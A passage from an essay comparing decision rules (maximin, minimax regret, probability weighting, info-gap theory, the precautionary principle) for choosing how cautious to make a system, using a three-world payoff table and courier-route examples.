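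A broad set is less of a problem for the handcuffed agent, because it may make the agent defer for longer but doesn't weaken its safety guarantee. The safety proof doesn't use the true world's initial probability, and the limit on deferring grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. In the earlier example with L = 999, a 1,000-bit world would raise the limit from about 690,000 steps to 69 million.

Under the other methods, a long list leads to inaction. With all three worlds on her list, the designer stays at level 0 and gives up a possible gain of 5 in World A or 6 in World B. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments by Chris Gaskett, who found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Offline learning's penalties on rare actions can have the same effect.

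New evidence can shorten the list, but someone may have to take a risk to get it. If the mentor drives through the ford and still receives rewards, the agent can rule out the twin world in which the first crossing ends the rewards.

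## Deciding when nothing about the curve can be computed or tested

A designer may have no mentor to try a risky action first, no guarantee she can calculate, and no safe way to test a less cautious setting. She may still be able to list a few worlds that seem possible and guess what each setting would gain in them. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing a setting from such a list, and *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares some of them by the axioms they satisfy. The main rules disagree about which setting to choose in the three-world table, shown here with each rule's scores in the lower rows.

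| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| World B | 0 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 6 | 1 |
| World C | 0 | 2 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Worst result | 0 | −1 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Largest regret | 6 | 7 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Average, equal weights | 0 | 1 | −4.3 | −5.7 | −3.7 | −7 |
| Average, weights 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.15 | −0.65 | 2.05 | −2.45 |

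### The best worst case

*Maximin* picks the setting whose worst result in any world is best, which here is level 0. Picking at random doesn't help, because any mixture that includes a looser level loses on average in World B or World C.

World C's probability doesn't affect this choice, even if it is one in a million. Puppe and Schlag (2006) examine the common objection that maximin concentrates on the world with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. They show that ignoring such a world can be consistent with Milnor's axioms if its payoffs are always below those in every other world. World C doesn't meet this condition, because levels 0 and 1 do as well there as in World A.

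Maximin can also ignore evidence. Manski (2022) recounts in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that the statistician Leonard Savage called it "ultrapessimistic" for this reason. Suppose level 1 gained nothing in World C, so that 0 was the best possible result there, and the designer runs noisy experiments, which can make a world unlikely but can't rule it out. Any plan to loosen the setting after encouraging results would then lose on average in World B or World C, because the results could be encouraging by chance. Maximin would therefore keep her at level 0 however strongly the experiments favoured World B.

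The choice of level 0 also depends on measuring results against the trusted policy, which makes every entry in the first column zero. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) notes that when every option can be arbitrarily bad, all decision rules typically count as maximin. Suppose the designer scored results in absolute terms and added a world in which an earthquake closed every road, so that every level scored −20 in that world. All six levels would then have the same worst result, and maximin could not choose between them.

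### The smallest regret

*Minimax regret* considers how far each setting could fall short of the best setting for the true world, and picks the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. The earthquake wouldn't affect this choice, since no setting could have done better. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) recommends the rule for choosing drug doses, partly because it is less pessimistic than maximin.

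In the three-world table it still picks level 0. The largest regret at level 0 is 6, in World B, where level 4 would have gained 6. The largest regret at level 1 is 7, because in World B the designer loses a point and also misses the gain of 6.

The designer's choice can change when she removes a level she wasn't going to choose. Without level 4, the best result in World B is 3. The largest regret is then 5 at level 0 and 4 at level 1, so the rule picks level 1, and removing a loose level has made her less cautious. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) says that people have recognised this weakness since Savage's original 1951 paper. The economist Jörg Stoye's axioms for the rule limit the problem. Under them, if some existing level does at least as well as a new one in each world, adding the new level can't change the choice unless the new level is itself chosen.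 *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts a similar condition. Level 4 matters because no other level does as well in World B. A designer who draws up her own list of levels should therefore check whether a slightly different list would change her choice.

Unlike maximin, minimax regret favours a random choice here. Manski gives a formula for two options when each is better in some world. If levels 0 and 4 were the only ones, the best chance of picking level 4 would be

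6 / (6 + 20) = 3/13

where 6 is the most that level 4 can gain over level 0, and 20 is the most it can lose. With all six levels available, she also has to count the 2 points that level 1 would gain in World C. If p is the chance of picking level 4, her average regret is 6(1 − p) in World B and 2(1 − p) + 22p in World C. These are equal at p = 2/13, which reduces the largest regret from 6 to about 5.1.

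For that small improvement, she accepts about a 15 per cent chance of going over the cliff if World C is true. The improvement doesn't look worth that risk if a fall would be irreversible, because the calculation averages over many draws and a designer with one system gets only one.

A firm with 13 separate branches could instead run two at level 4 and eleven at level 0. The average is the same, but in World C the firm would lose two branches for certain instead of risking all of them. That helps only if damage at one branch can't spread to the others. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of equal treatment may forbid such a split, and that having to make one choice for all raises the maximum regret.

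The rule can be used in practice when experts can't agree on a model. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes a study that applied it to climate policy. The researchers treated each of several credible climate models as possibly correct instead of averaging them into one forecast.

### Weighing the worlds by probability

If the designer can give each world a probability, she can pick the setting with the highest average result. Randomising among settings never improves on that choice, because a mixture's average result can't be higher than that of the best setting in it.

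She picks level 1 with equal weights and level 4 with weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. If Worlds A and B are equally likely, the best choice switches from level 4 to level 1 when World C's probability rises above about 15.4 per cent. Levels 2 and 3 are never best. Raising that probability from 15 to 16 per cent therefore moves the setting across most of the range, though few people could defend a difference of one percentage point in a rough guess.

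Equal weights come from Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats worlds as equally likely when there is no reason to think otherwise. Sniedovich (2007) contrasts this principle with maximin in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, using sealed envelopes. One contains either $201 or $202, and another could contain as little as $2 or as much as $500 million. Someone following maximin would open the first, while someone following Laplace's principle would open the second.

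The principle also depends on how she counts the worlds. Suppose she divides World A into three versions that differ only in the colour of the road signs, and does the same with World B. She now has seven worlds, so World C's weight falls from a third to a seventh. The best choice moves from level 1 to level 4, although nothing about the roads has changed.

Manski warns against "incredible certitude", his term for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. A designer who writes 0.10 when she means "somewhere between 0.02 and 0.30" hides that her range includes both answers. She could calculate the best level at each end of the range. If the best level is the same throughout the range, her rough guess is good enough.

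### How wrong the estimate can be

Decision theory normally covers only the possible worlds that someone has listed, as Manski also points out. In *info-gap theory*, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, the designer starts with a single best estimate and states the lowest result she needs. For each setting, she finds how wrong the estimate could be with that result still guaranteed, then picks the setting that tolerates the most error.

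Suppose her best estimate is World A, and the error could be up to h points at level 1, 2h at level 2 and so on, because she knows less about looser settings. The largest h that a level tolerates, called its robustness, is

(estimated gain − required gain) / level

If she only needs to match the trusted policy, she stays at level 0, which is certain to do so. If she needs a gain of 1, level 0 is certain to fail. Levels 1 to 4 then have robustness values of 1, 1.5, 1.33 and 0.5, so she picks level 2. If she needs a gain of 3, she picks level 3.

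In info-gap theory, the choice depends on what the decision maker needs. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, applies this to the "innovation dilemma", a choice between a familiar option and one that looks better but is more uncertain. The decision maker should keep the familiar option if it is reliably good enough and change if it clearly isn't. Ben-Haim argues that the most robust option is often also the most likely to meet the requirement, even when nobody knows the probabilities.

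The first of Sniedovich's two objections is that the theory isn't new, because it is a special case of maximin. The designer chooses a setting and an error size, and then faces the worst world within that error. The designer's payoff is the error size if the result meets her requirement, and zero otherwise.

His second, more damaging objection is that the analysis covers only the neighbourhood of one estimate, which is probably poor under severe uncertainty. At level 2, a robustness of 1.5 allows for an error of 3 points, but in World C the estimate is wrong by 24. The robustness would be the same if nobody had thought of World C, or if the fall there were a thousand points deeper. The choice of level also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the designer needs a gain of 1, she picks level 4 when she starts from World B and level 1 when she starts from World C.

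Ben-Haim replies that worst-case analysis requires a meaningful worst case, while info-gap theory is for situations where nobody can say how large the error might be. The analyst has to judge whether the robustness is large enough to cover a wide range of errors or so small that it justifies confidence only near the estimate.

The reply fairly describes what the theory is for, but that judgement is the difficult part. A designer will know that an allowance of 3 points is too small only if she has already thought of World C, because the calculation won't reveal it. Info-gap theory is therefore more useful when her estimates might be off by a few points than when she might have missed a sharp drop in performance.

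### Putting catastrophe first

The precautionary principle is common in environmental law. According to the Rio Declaration, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A designer can't use that to choose a particular level of caution. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) examines a more exact version proposed by other philosophers. Under this version, the designer first minimises the probability of catastrophe, and compares ordinary gains and losses only between options that tie.

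If a result of −20 counts as a catastrophe, levels 0 and 1 tie because neither can cause one. The rule then picks level 1 as long as World B is less than two-thirds likely. The designer doesn't need to know how likely World C is, so the leap at 15.4 per cent disappears. The principle helps most in cases like this, where the possible harm differs in kind from ordinary losses and nobody can estimate its probability well. Stefánsson accepts that in such cases the rule may work better in practice than trying to calculate expected values.

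It can also give up a large average gain. If World C had a probability of one in a million and the other two worlds were equally likely, the designer would still choose level 1, with an average gain of about 0.5, over level 4, with an average gain of about 4.5.

Stefánsson's main objection concerns harms that come in degrees. Suppose a government defines a catastrophe as a certain number of patients in intensive care. Its experts agree that without a lockdown the number of patients would stay at least one below that threshold, and the government decides that the economic gain justifies avoiding a lockdown. Then another expert, the least reliable of them, predicts one more patient, which would reach the threshold. If there is any chance that he is right, no economic gain can justify avoiding the lockdown.

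A vague threshold doesn't solve the problem. A designer might face a long series of settings, each slightly looser and more profitable than the one before. No single step is large enough to count as crossing into catastrophe, so she prefers each setting to the previous one. But the last setting is clearly catastrophic and the first is clearly not, so she also prefers the first to the last. Her preferences form a cycle, so if she refuses to choose any setting when she prefers another, she can't choose at all.

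Forbidding every option that might cause a catastrophe leads to a simpler kind of paralysis, because the trusted policy might cause one too, and the ban would then cover keeping the present system. Choosing the option with the smallest chance of catastrophe avoids this, but a tiny difference between two very small probabilities could then outweigh every other consideration. Stefánsson notes that the precautionary principle may also permit each chemical in a set while forbidding the set as a whole, even if the chemicals don't interact. A designer who loosens a system repeatedly faces the same difficulty, since the principle may permit each step but forbid the series.

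### Changing the problem instead of the number

The rules disagree mainly because the loss in World C is so large and nobody knows whether World C is true. A designer may find it easier to reduce that loss, or to find out whether World C is true, than to decide which rule is right. If the loss were less than 6 points instead of 20, equal weights would favour level 4 over level 1. If it were less than 4, minimax regret would no longer favour level 0 either.

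The designer can reduce the loss by making steps reversible. The courier firm could keep a tow truck near any lane it hasn't used before, and a company could delay permanent deletions for a week. The designer then assumes that someone will notice the damage in time and that the recovery works, which she can test by staging a failure. She no longer has to assume that she can see a cliff in advance.

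If she limits the stakes of each decision, she doesn't have to assume she knows how bad the worst world is. If she runs level 4 on a twentieth of the firm's deliveries, she loses 1 point in World C instead of 20, and she also learns from the result which of the three worlds is true. Restricting what a system can spend or reach can help create the margin between acceptable and catastrophic plans that TurnTrout's theorem assumes. But the limit has to contain the damage, and a small trial may not resemble full use, since a lane that copes with one van may jam with twenty.

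A single setting for the whole system assumes that every case needs the same amount of caution. The designer can instead have the system defer to people in unfamiliar cases, as Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor. If the cases passed to people accounted for more than 80 per cent of the loss in World C, and people handled them safely, the remaining loss would be below 4 points. The designer would give up any gains from the system in those cases. The system also has to recognise which cases are unfamiliar, and on a map a lane with a ford may look like any other lane.

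She can also improve performance without loosening, by improving the trusted policy itself. An improvement of 3 points in every world would give her as much as maximin could guarantee if she knew that World C was false. For example, experienced drivers might find a better usual road without relying on the app's predictions. She still needs evidence that the new policy is as safe as the old one before she trusts it.

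Last, she can get the one piece of information that would change her choice, so that she relies less on guessed probabilities. This table compares three perfectly reliable tests, each revealing only whether one particular world is true. She picks a single level after seeing the result.

| What she learns | Guaranteed gain | Largest regret | Average gain, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 | 1.0 |
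| Whether World A is true | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Whether World B is true | 2 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Whether World C is true | 2 | 2 | 3.7 |

The test for World C is best or tied for best in every column. If World C is true, she picks level 1 and gains 2. If it is false, level 4 is best under both minimax regret and equal weights, and levels 2 and 4 tie under maximin. With equal weights, the test is worth up to 2.7 points. The test for World A neither raises the guarantee nor lowers the largest regret, because World A may be false, and she then faces the same hard choice without knowing whether World B or World C is true.

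She needs a test that doesn't involve trying the dangerous setting, such as sending someone to look at the ford. The result must also be able to change her choice. Under each of the four scoring rows in the first table, she would choose the same level whether the fall in World C is 10 points or 20, so finding out which it is would not help her.
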